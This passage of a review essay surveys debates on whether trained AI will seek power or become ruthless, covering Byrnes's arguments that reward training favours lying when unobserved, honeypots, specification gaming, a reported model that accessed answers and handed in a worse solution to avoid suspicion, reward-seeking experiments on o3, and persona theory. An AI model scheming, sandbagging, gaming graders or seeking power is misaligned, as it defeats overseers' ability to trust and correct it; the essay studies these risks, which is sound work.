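No real agent will have absolute power, but coming close is almost as good. Suppose an agent gets the prize it names with probability 97% and each of the others with probability 1%. The hard-to-please agent now expects 0.97, nearly twice what it expects from the boost ticket. The easily pleased agent expects 0.99, slightly less than it expects from the veto. Both would do well with near-absolute power, but only the hard-to-please agent has much reason to pursue it. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, it would still give up its boost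 ticket to try, as long as its chance of success was above about 52%. The easily pleased agent would keep its veto even if success were certain.

Power may also fail to help an agent that cares about its own acts. If it wants a world in which it never seized control, it can't bring that world about once it has seized control. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. For agents that care only about results, though, his argument is a good one.

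The usefulness of power best predicts the behavior of an AI that has a good chance of overpowering everyone else. Tarsney thinks it may predict fairly little about future AIs if they live among many people, companies and other AIs of similar strength. Even the most powerful people today are nowhere near absolute power, and trying to gain more is risky and means giving up things such as a quiet private life.

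### Where the two papers part

| | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Can the value of one outcome tell us about another? | No | Yes, but similar outcomes can't have especially similar values |
| Are high and low values equally common? | Yes, on either side of the average | Not necessarily |
| Can two acts lead to the same outcome? | No, because each world includes the act | Yes |
| What counts as convergence? | A better than 1/*n* chance of choosing an act from a list of *n* | A prediction about a choice between two options that holds for every distribution meeting his conditions |
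| What does a random agent favour? | Less chance, more later choices and unchanged desires | Larger sets of available lotteries, where the sets are comparable |

Whether two different acts can lead to the same outcome matters most for predicting whether an agent will seek survival and resources. If they can, an agent that stays alive can bring about nearly every outcome it could by dying, and many more. Otherwise, the agent also places a random value on each means, which may outweigh its usefulness.

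Neither paper shows that the goals of real AIs will be close to random. Gallow assumes this only to see what would follow, and he ends by calling for empirical work on what, if anything, future AIs will want. Tarsney writes that his arguments don't rule out that AIs will predictably have values that make them uninterested in power, or values good enough that their power would do no harm. He thinks the most useful calculation would be how likely an AI is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. That would require a well-supported estimate of how goals are distributed among the systems people actually build, including how many would be easily satisfied.

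## Whether training by reward selects for ruthless agents

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will be ruthless without relying on a distribution of goals. He starts from the need to explain how an AI could run a company for years without human help. If that took 100 decisions, and only one option in ten was good each time, the chance of guessing them all right would be one in 10^100.

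Byrnes thinks only two ways of finding good actions work in practice. An AI can want something to happen and search for actions that will bring it about, which makes it a consequentialist agent (the term has nothing to do with the ethical theory). Or it can imitate skilled people, as LLMs learn to do in pretraining. The rest of his argument goes like this:

1. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to search.
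2. Search picks whatever means work best, unless something in the AI's goals counts against them.
3. Nobody knows how to give such an AI goals that reliably count against lying, stealing and killing.
4. So superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it.

Several commenters asked how Byrnes knew there were only two ways. He conceded that conventional programming can do impressive things, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if there were another promising route, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. Not having heard of one is weak evidence about methods nobody has invented yet. Mixtures of the two ways are a more immediate problem for the argument, since an AI might search for good plans only among those that a decent person would consider. Byrnes expects the human influence on such an AI to fade as it learns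 more from results.

### What search does to a goal

Suppose an AI scores plans by how many parcels they would deliver. An honest plan would deliver 100, and a plan that includes sabotaging a rival firm's vans would deliver 110. The AI picks the second plan, without any malice towards the rival, because its score doesn't count the damage to the vans. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one like this.

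Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they can make even a kind-sounding goal dangerous. The goal "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an effort to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, and one way to do that is to drug the human by force. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthless AIs playing chess or designing computer chips.

A commenter pointed out that a planner scores its own picture of what would happen rather than the world itself. It does this using concepts it has learned, which could include loyalty or keeping promises. If the delivery AI took 20 points off for sabotage, the second plan would score 90 and lose. The commenter also warned that a long search might find plans that the AI mistakenly scores as loyal. But an AI has to avoid fooling itself in order to succeed at anything difficult, so the techniques that make it capable might also protect its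 social goals.

That hope is speculative, but the commenter was right that search alone doesn't make an agent ruthless. The agent's goals must also leave out or misrepresent other people's interests. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on what goals training gives an AI.

### From "lying is bad" to "getting caught is bad"

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that almost every reward function in the research literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. These reward functions depend only on the AI's visible behaviour or the state of the world, not on its thoughts, so a trainer can punish only the lies that someone notices.

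In an invented example, an AI writes reports. It gets 5 points for an honest report, 10 for a lie that nobody notices and −10 for a lie that the trainer catches. The trainer checks nine reports in ten, and the AI can tell which ones.

| What the AI does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 5 |
| Always lies | (0.9 × −10) + (0.1 × 10) = −8 |
| Lies only when nobody is checking | (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 10) = 5.5 |

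Selective lying scores best, though constant lying scores very badly. Selective lying would still score highest, at 5.05, if the trainer checked 99 reports in 100.

An advantage that small could easily disappear. If working out whether anyone was checking took 0.1 points off the AI's score for each report, honesty would score higher. A commenter argued similarly that a person who faked affection for friends and secretly exploited them would do badly in the long run, because people are good at reading one another. Byrnes replied that it is easy to keep two stories straight, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks most people find lying emotionally draining, not mentally difficult.

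Byrnes also doubts that a preference for simple rules would favour honesty. A game-playing system can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a much more capable AI could learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will find out. This is plausible if the AI can accurately judge when it is safe to lie. But the commenter expected the trainers' checks to improve along with the AI, in which case its opportunities to lie might stay rare and risky.

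Trainers can also set traps, called honeypots, that look like chances to misbehave unseen. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doesn't think they would change what an AI wants. He imagines a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is harshly punished each time. Later there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners abroad. The man will get on the bus, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him enjoy prison.

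The analogy assumes part of what Byrnes wants to prove. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, but training helps determine what an AI wants. Byrnes answers that an AI can learn rules only by sometimes breaking them, and no trainer will catch every violation, so the AI will learn from experience that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded. How much this matters depends on how often violations go undetected and whether the AI generalizes from a few minor successes.

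Byrnes's simplest argument for a very general lesson is that a copy of the AI outside the laboratory could help with almost any goal. The copy could buy more computing power for an AI trying to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one trying to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that this argument is "not airtight", because training often fails to find the most effective strategy.

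### Specification gaming

AI researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement learning systems before LLMs became dominant know the problem from experience.

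Two of the best-known cases date from 2016 and 2017. In the first, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets whenever they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than human players. In the second, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only seemed to be grasping it.

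Neither system knew it was cheating. The robot didn't know there were judges, and training strengthened the movements they approved of. These cases are good evidence that a reward can differ from what its designers want and that training will reinforce behavior that exploits the difference, but they are much weaker evidence of ruthlessness.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that comes closer, from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Unlike the robot, it considered what an observer would think. Byrnes's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, though one incident can't show how common it is or what caused it.

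Faulty rewards may not cause all such cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a speculation that LLMs learn persistence from tasks with perfectly good rewards, and that this persistence leads them to cheat when a task is too hard. If so, correcting the rewards wouldn't be enough to stop the cheating. Byrnes is worried about behaviour that developers can't see. He doesn't count the obvious lies of OpenAI's model o3 as an example, because developers know how to train away behaviour they can easily see.

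### Whether a trained system wants reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained system may not be trying to get reward, because reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". They needn't become more interested in the reward signal in their brain, since they probably weren't thinking about it when they bought the pizza.

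Turner then considers an AI whose trainer presses a button to reward it each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the AI later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But this would train it to keep pressing the button and neglect the rubbish, so an AI that cares about clearing up rubbish has a reason not to. Turner counts an agent as pursuing reward if it reliably prefers getting a reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting a reward.

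Some proofs show that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner says their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, a learner would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine, as long as the drug was rewarding enough. A real agent that tried every action, as the proofs require, would soon die.

Training keeps the agents that get the most reward, but Turner argues that those agents need not want reward. Evolution favoured genes that left many descendants, yet people mostly don't care about maximising their number of descendants. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours wanting to reach red objects just as strongly as it favours wanting reward.

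It isn't true by definition that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. But this offers little protection against ruthlessness, because an AI that cared only about rubbish might knock people over to get to it. Byrnes's argument about an AI having a copy of itself on the outside also applies whether the AI wants to write a good paper or only to impress whoever grades it.

Turner's essay also concerns methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a learned model of the world to plan ahead. He thought its main lessons applied more widely, but he had not yet analysed pretrained language models. The text used in pretraining discusses rewards and AIs that pursue them, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that these models already have.

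Højmark and colleagues found signs of this in versions of o3 that had received no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents saying that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewarded finishing the task. They trained others on documents saying that it rewarded honesty. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

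The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, so it wasn't just following a fixed habit. But the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake, and the experiment's definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes models that please graders for some other purpose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that similar motives may be at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. For example, an AI that wants a high score only on its current task has less reason to plan a takeover than one that wants high scores forever.

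### When training produces the intended goal

Optimists can point out that systems often learn what their trainers wanted. The experiment with the coin-seeking agent includes both a failure and a remedy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end.

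This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Specification gaming comes from a reward that doesn't match what people want, but here the reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues think the problem arises only when training is varied enough to teach real skills and some other goal is correlated with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

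Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and doing it more often helped further. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end collected it more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. It had never seen one in the other 80%, so it must have learned something more general than a list of places.

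Varied training didn't always work so quickly. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, another agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over a larger and larger area, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite big. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent developed a preference for colour that its trainers hadn't chosen.

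These results count against the idea that training leaves an agent with an arbitrary goal. But the remedy worked because the researchers could separate the coin from the end of the level and reward the right choice. The same method could separate honesty from not getting caught only if they punished lies that nobody had noticed. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims, so more varied training may give the grader nothing to penalise.

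Honeypots partly solve this problem, because they let trainers check a report when the AI believes nobody will. If they are convincing enough, they can serve the same purpose as the randomly placed coins. Making them convincing becomes harder as AIs get better at recognising tests.

Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If training makes an AI's desires match the reward function too closely, the AI will exploit the flaws in that function. If trainers stop adjusting its desires early to avoid this, they may leave it with a goal it picked up by accident, such as running to the right. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

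### Why most people are not ruthless

Humans are the most obvious counterexample to Byrnes's argument. People learn from rewards and make long-term plans, and have built a civilisation this way, but most of them aren't ruthless. A commenter complained that the dialogue never answered this point. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans an unusual reward function, which includes social instincts.

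In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) calls one of these instincts *Approval Reward*. You feel good when a friend seems pleased with you and bad when she seems annoyed. You then have the same feelings when she isn't there but you imagine what she would think. Eventually you take pride in being honest even when nobody will ever know.

Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would have this effect on a robot. If its owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever they saw it follow a rule, the robot would learn to want someone to *notice* it following rules. He thinks the human brain is different because its reward system responds partly to a person's own thoughts. In the example about reports, suppose the reward function could detect an intention to lie and deducted 6 points for it. An unnoticed lie would then earn 4 points instead of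 10, so honesty would earn more than lying even when nobody was checking.

Engineers don't know how to build this. They would have to read an AI's intentions reliably, and Byrnes warns that using those readings in training could teach the AI to disguise its thoughts. His account of the human version is also a hypothesis, based on proposed groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. But in *Reward Function Design* he says that human social instincts seem to prove that suitable reward functions exist, and that argument doesn't depend on whether his biology is right.

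Copying these instincts might not be enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) also discusses *Sympathy Reward*, the pleasure people take in a friend's happiness. An AI with only this instinct might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward should help by making the AI respect what people want, but he worries about which beings it would care about. Humans can be indifferent to flies and fond of teddy bears, and an AI that hadn't grown up with a human body in a human community might make much worse distinctions.

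Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether human decency depends on at least a slim chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to think of lies so safe that it wouldn't picture anyone finding out. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them. If an AI's pride worked like this, it might stay honest even after it became too powerful to punish.

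One commenter thought the attention to brain circuits was unnecessary. He or she argued that people became mostly decent because others preferred trustworthy partners and learned to spot fakes, and that developers could put AIs under similar pressure. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward function itself, while engineers usually write an AI's reward function by hand and leave it fixed. He also argued that a clever enough ruthless agent could copy any honest behaviour that helped it and drop that behaviour when it stopped helping. He concluded that training would at best favour neither honest nor ruthless agents, and would more probably favour ruthless ones.

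Evolution is an awkward case for this argument, because it gave people love and curiosity instead of a single-minded drive to have as many grandchildren as possible. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution had no way to build such a drive, and because humans aren't good enough at planning to make it work. He thinks neither limit would apply to advanced AI. But if a ruthless agent only gets as much reward as an honest one, other factors determine which of them training produces, such as where the AI starts and how much of a disadvantage deception is. The copying argument also assumes that trainers can't see what the AI is thinking.

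### What would count against the argument

When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that would confuse him to different degrees. All of them involve reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming:

- **He would definitely be confused** if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from scratch in this way and got one that wasn't ruthless.
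- **He would probably be confused** if a model had so much of this training that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable in any language, and it still wasn't ruthless.
- **He might be confused** if such training gave models abilities that they would almost never have shown after pretraining alone, with a probability of something like one in 10^100.

He added that he could be confused without changing his mind, since he might find an explanation. The first result would be the cleanest test, but companies have little reason to do without pretraining.

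Byrnes would give little weight to the good behaviour of today's chatbots. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, published in July 2026, he says that LLMs mostly fall outside his claim because they don't choose their actions primarily through reinforcement learning and search. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, but it means that the systems people can study most easily can't refute the claim, and that their misbehaviour is also weaker evidence for it.

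A fairer test would follow one model through more and more reinforcement learning and measure whether its honesty came to depend less on what it thought graders wanted. If that dependence weakened, even without any reward for the model's private thoughts, Byrnes's claim that such training favours not getting caught would look doubtful. It would be hard to keep the model from realising that it was in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a conflict between users and graders as a test, and sided with the users because they thought the test rewarded doing so.

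## Whether learning from human text makes a mind less ruthless

Byrnes makes a large concession by exempting today's chatbots, which learned to imitate mostly decent people. It means pretraining on human writing has produced capable systems that mostly behave decently, and he says nobody knows how to produce such systems with rewards. He and the optimists disagree about whether the effect of pretraining will last as AI becomes more capable.

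### Characters learned from text

To predict a story well, a model has to predict the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a pretrained version of Claude completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this takes some grasp of what each of them wants and knows.

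Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that pretraining gives an LLM a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. They think later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to. If they are right, an AI's goals come from characters that people have written about. Staples and human welfare are then not equally likely goals, because people write far more about love, money and revenge than about staples.

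The theory also predicts the effects of later training. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, because some characters are more likely than others to respond in that way. In one experiment, researchers trained an LLM to put security flaws in code when users asked only for ordinary code. The LLM then began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model starts with these probabilities for the Assistant's character, and then trains on one piece of insecure code that nobody asked for:

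| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 25% |

A second example would raise the probability of malice to about 69%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would be about equally likely to provide it, so the probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Researchers did find that training on the same code no longer made a model broadly malicious if the prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. They don't think all later training works exactly like this kind of updating, but treating it that way explains an otherwise very odd result.

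When researchers made GPT-4o misbehave through similar training, a pattern in the model's internal activity grew stronger. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase the misbehaviour by strengthening the pattern and reduce it by weakening the pattern. The training seems to have made the model act more like the villains it had already learned to represent.

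The human text that models learn from includes stories about villainous AIs. When Anthropic researchers had Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training after pretraining had encouraged this, so the model probably took the idea from stories about AI. A mind that has read about AI risk is much more likely to choose paperclips than a mind whose goal is drawn at random. Developers can also use this effect to improve a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished model behave better, and that adding descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

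### The actress and the part

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, denies that learning to predict people makes a system like them. Suppose a web page lists 10,403 followed by its prime factors, 101 and 103. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder when the numbers are large.

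Predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can predict their mistakes. She can play the part perfectly without being prone to those mistakes herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking like humans.

Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that the task keeps getting harder beyond the human level, but didn't think this supported Yudkowsky's conclusion. One pointed out that whether a system thinks differently should depend on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors too, since they predict what they will sense next. We therefore can't tell whether a system's mind is alien or familiar just from knowing that it learned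 by prediction. Byrnes doesn't accept Yudkowsky's argument either.

If a model trained on human text is like an actress playing a part, whether it is ruthless depends less on how it thinks than on whether it wants anything. An actress who plays a hospice nurse perfectly will comfort the patient, and she is dangerous only if she has aims of her own and a reason to abandon the part.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether an LLM has goals of its own, apart from those of the Assistant it plays. At one extreme, the LLM is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. At the other, it has no goals and only works out what the Assistant would do, much as an operating system runs a program. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a message in which a user tossed a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would get an easy question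 about dice, and if tails, it would have to help poison a city's water supply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. In many variations of this test, the version of the model with only pretraining usually gave both results about the same probability.

Text prediction alone would not explain why the model favoured the result the Assistant would like, so later training did more than choose a character. It is unclear whether the LLM itself acquired preferences or the Assistant's preferences affected other text.

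A system could also deceive people without containing a dishonest character. Suppose an LLM can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If trainers reward the LLM for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would truthfully say that he didn't know, so checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

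Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining would make an AI more likely to have goals that don't belong to any character. This could be especially likely in jobs unlike anything in human writing, such as directly running hundreds of factories. Companies greatly increased this training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory still predicted the behaviour of AI assistants as well as before.

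### Byrnes's either-or and the sealed box

Byrnes thinks human-like character will last only while imitation supplies most of an AI's abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that one of two things will happen:

- **LLMs remain imitators.** They never get far beyond what people have written, so they never become superintelligent. Someone eventually builds a superintelligence of another kind, which searches for ways to bring about the outcomes it wants.
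- **Someone takes LLMs far beyond human knowledge.** Byrnes thinks the only way to do this is to give them the full power of that kind of search.

Either way, the superintelligence is ruthless unless someone has found a way to prevent it. Byrnes expects the first.

The optimist in the dialogue objects that people rarely get far beyond their training data either, since even a leading expert usually goes only one small step further than everyone else. Byrnes answers that humanity as a whole has gone much further. People invented language, science and industry without any examples to copy, using the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa.

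In the comments, he proposes testing whether AI could do the same by leaving millions of LLMs in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks LLMs like today's could not make comparable progress because, although they could write textbooks for one another, they struggle with large numbers of connected ideas that were missing from their training. He compares this to asking people who have never seen linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts, leaving notes for whoever comes next. However good the notes were, nobody would have time to absorb the existing ideas and add to them.

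The LLMs would therefore have to keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries, and they would need some way to decide which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, mistakes would build up. If each new idea had a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that the first 1,000 were all sound would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Byrnes concludes that the LLMs would have to test their ideas against results, and that this test would act as an objective. After centuries of learning from it, they would have lost nearly everything they had learned from human writing, including their decency.

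One commenter asked why an AI couldn't imitate the way humans invent things, including their social motives. People who invent things also test ideas against results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that LLMs are good at copying what people know but not how people learn. If an LLM read the diaries of 1,000 people who had each spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, it would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. It wouldn't learn how to make sense of a subject that nobody had invented yet. Byrnes's reply describes a limit of LLMs, but it doesn't show that an AI that *could* learn like a person would lose its social motives.

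Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep such an AI decent, partly by repeating its character training as it learned. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, and they often notice when achieving a smaller goal has harmed something more important to them. Byrnes expected the character training to stop working eventually, because it depends on the links between words and behaviour that the model learned from human text. If everyone on the internet always lied after promising to be honest, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. As a model moves away from human text, we have less reason to expect its promises to mean what ours do.

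That is a good reason to worry about an AI that learns unsupervised for a very long time. But learning new subjects needn't erase the meanings it learned earlier. A physicist can study particles for forty years without forgetting what honesty is. Developers could also keep including human writing in the training to preserve its influence.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Byrnes published his dialogue in February 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found much of the AI's proof unclear and said it felt like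 the work of someone on psychedelics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. An unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it in August and failed, though it made progress on a related problem (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

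These results cast doubt on Byrnes's first possibility, that LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitation and so can't go far beyond human knowledge. If that were true, they shouldn't be able to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. Perhaps imitation can take LLMs further than Byrnes thought, or perhaps much of their ability now comes from reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics because a computer can check the answers. If reinforcement learning is the explanation, LLMs are already moving towards his second possibility, and he should expect them to become more ruthless.

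It is hard to tell how much pretraining and later training each contribute. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during later training, and another in which LLMs struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text.

Byrnes could answer that proving these conjectures doesn't create a new field of knowledge, since people had already stated them and developed the mathematics around them. A proof checker also removes the difficulty he raises about the sealed box, because it would reject each unsound step as it appeared and keep mistakes from building up. There is no comparable way to check whether a new concept is worth having or whether a young science is on the right track. Working for three hours on a problem someone else chose is also very different from choosing one's own problems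 for centuries.

People's poor understanding of the proofs gives this answer some support. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. But people may come to understand the proofs better as they study them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

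Byrnes's answer is reasonable, but it narrows his claim about imitation. LLMs can evidently go well beyond what people have achieved, at least where a computer can check the work. The case against the either-or would be much stronger if LLMs spent years developing a subject of their own, without a proof checker, and were still decent at the end.

### Human faults and human-like risks

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, say they think the evidence already favours the optimists. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AIs built with methods like today's will have alien goals and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of chatbots flattering users, cheating at programming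 and, in one instance, praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human faults.

They also complain that no amount of good behaviour seems to count against the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison is of limited help because we already know how rarely colleagues poison people. We would also learn less from the cookies if someone had spent months rewarding the colleague for seeming friendly.

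Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think a better comparison is the way a brain learns. Evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a network. They write that "you do get what you train for," much as someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is wrong will very probably think so too.

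Training shapes an AI's goals, which is a good reason not to expect arbitrary ones, but this is reassuring only if trainers reward the right things. If an AI gets the most reward by lying whenever nobody checks its reports, training could teach it to do that.

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix such problems while AIs are still too weak to take over. They expect AIs to go through a stage of resembling Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off like a tool but not powerful enough to conquer the world. As with scheming, though, trial and error helps less if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. One commenter added that goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human would probably have selfish preferences that other people didn't share.

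Amodei takes a middle position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He describes the usual argument for power-seeking as the claim that an AI trained to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs will learn that power helps with all of them, and will generalise this to seeking power in the real world. Amodei thinks that people who find this conclusive are mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for a proof. The argument assumes an AI with one narrow goal, whereas he thinks models get many human-like motives from pretraining. He adds that training can also teach models *how* to do a job. For example, an AI that has learned to ask before spending money needn't calculate each time whether asking serves its goal.

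Amodei still thinks human-like AIs could be dangerous. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours could be persistent and destructive. An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. It might think it is in a video game that it can win only by eliminating everyone else. It might enjoy power for its own sake, as some people do. He therefore considers catastrophe a real risk, but doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that it is probable. Because this position doesn't depend on any particular story, it is harder to refute than the one he criticises, but it also gives little idea of how large the risk is.

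Amodei also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check as people do. Companies train their AIs in similar ways, and many AIs may come from the same few pretrained models, so they could share the same flaws. If ten AIs each had a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that all ten were dangerous would be one in 10^20 if the risks were independent, but 1% if the AIs were all copies of one model.

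## What trained AI systems have done

Since 2025, researchers have tested trained models for most of the traits in this debate, including stable goals, an interest in power, and a willingness to cheat or harm people to get results. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company. These systems all learned first from human text, so their behavior is weak evidence about the different kind of superintelligence that Byrnes fears most. It is better evidence on whether human text and careful training will keep a capable system decent, as the optimists hope.

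### Stable preferences and erratic mistakes

An agent can't pursue a goal ruthlessly for long unless the goal is fairly stable. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for stable goals by asking 23 LLMs to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

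No utility function fits circular preferences, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader could repeatedly charge an agent with these preferences to swap one fruit for another. More capable models showed circular preferences less often, and the largest models showed them less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They also seemed to value some situations for their likely consequences.

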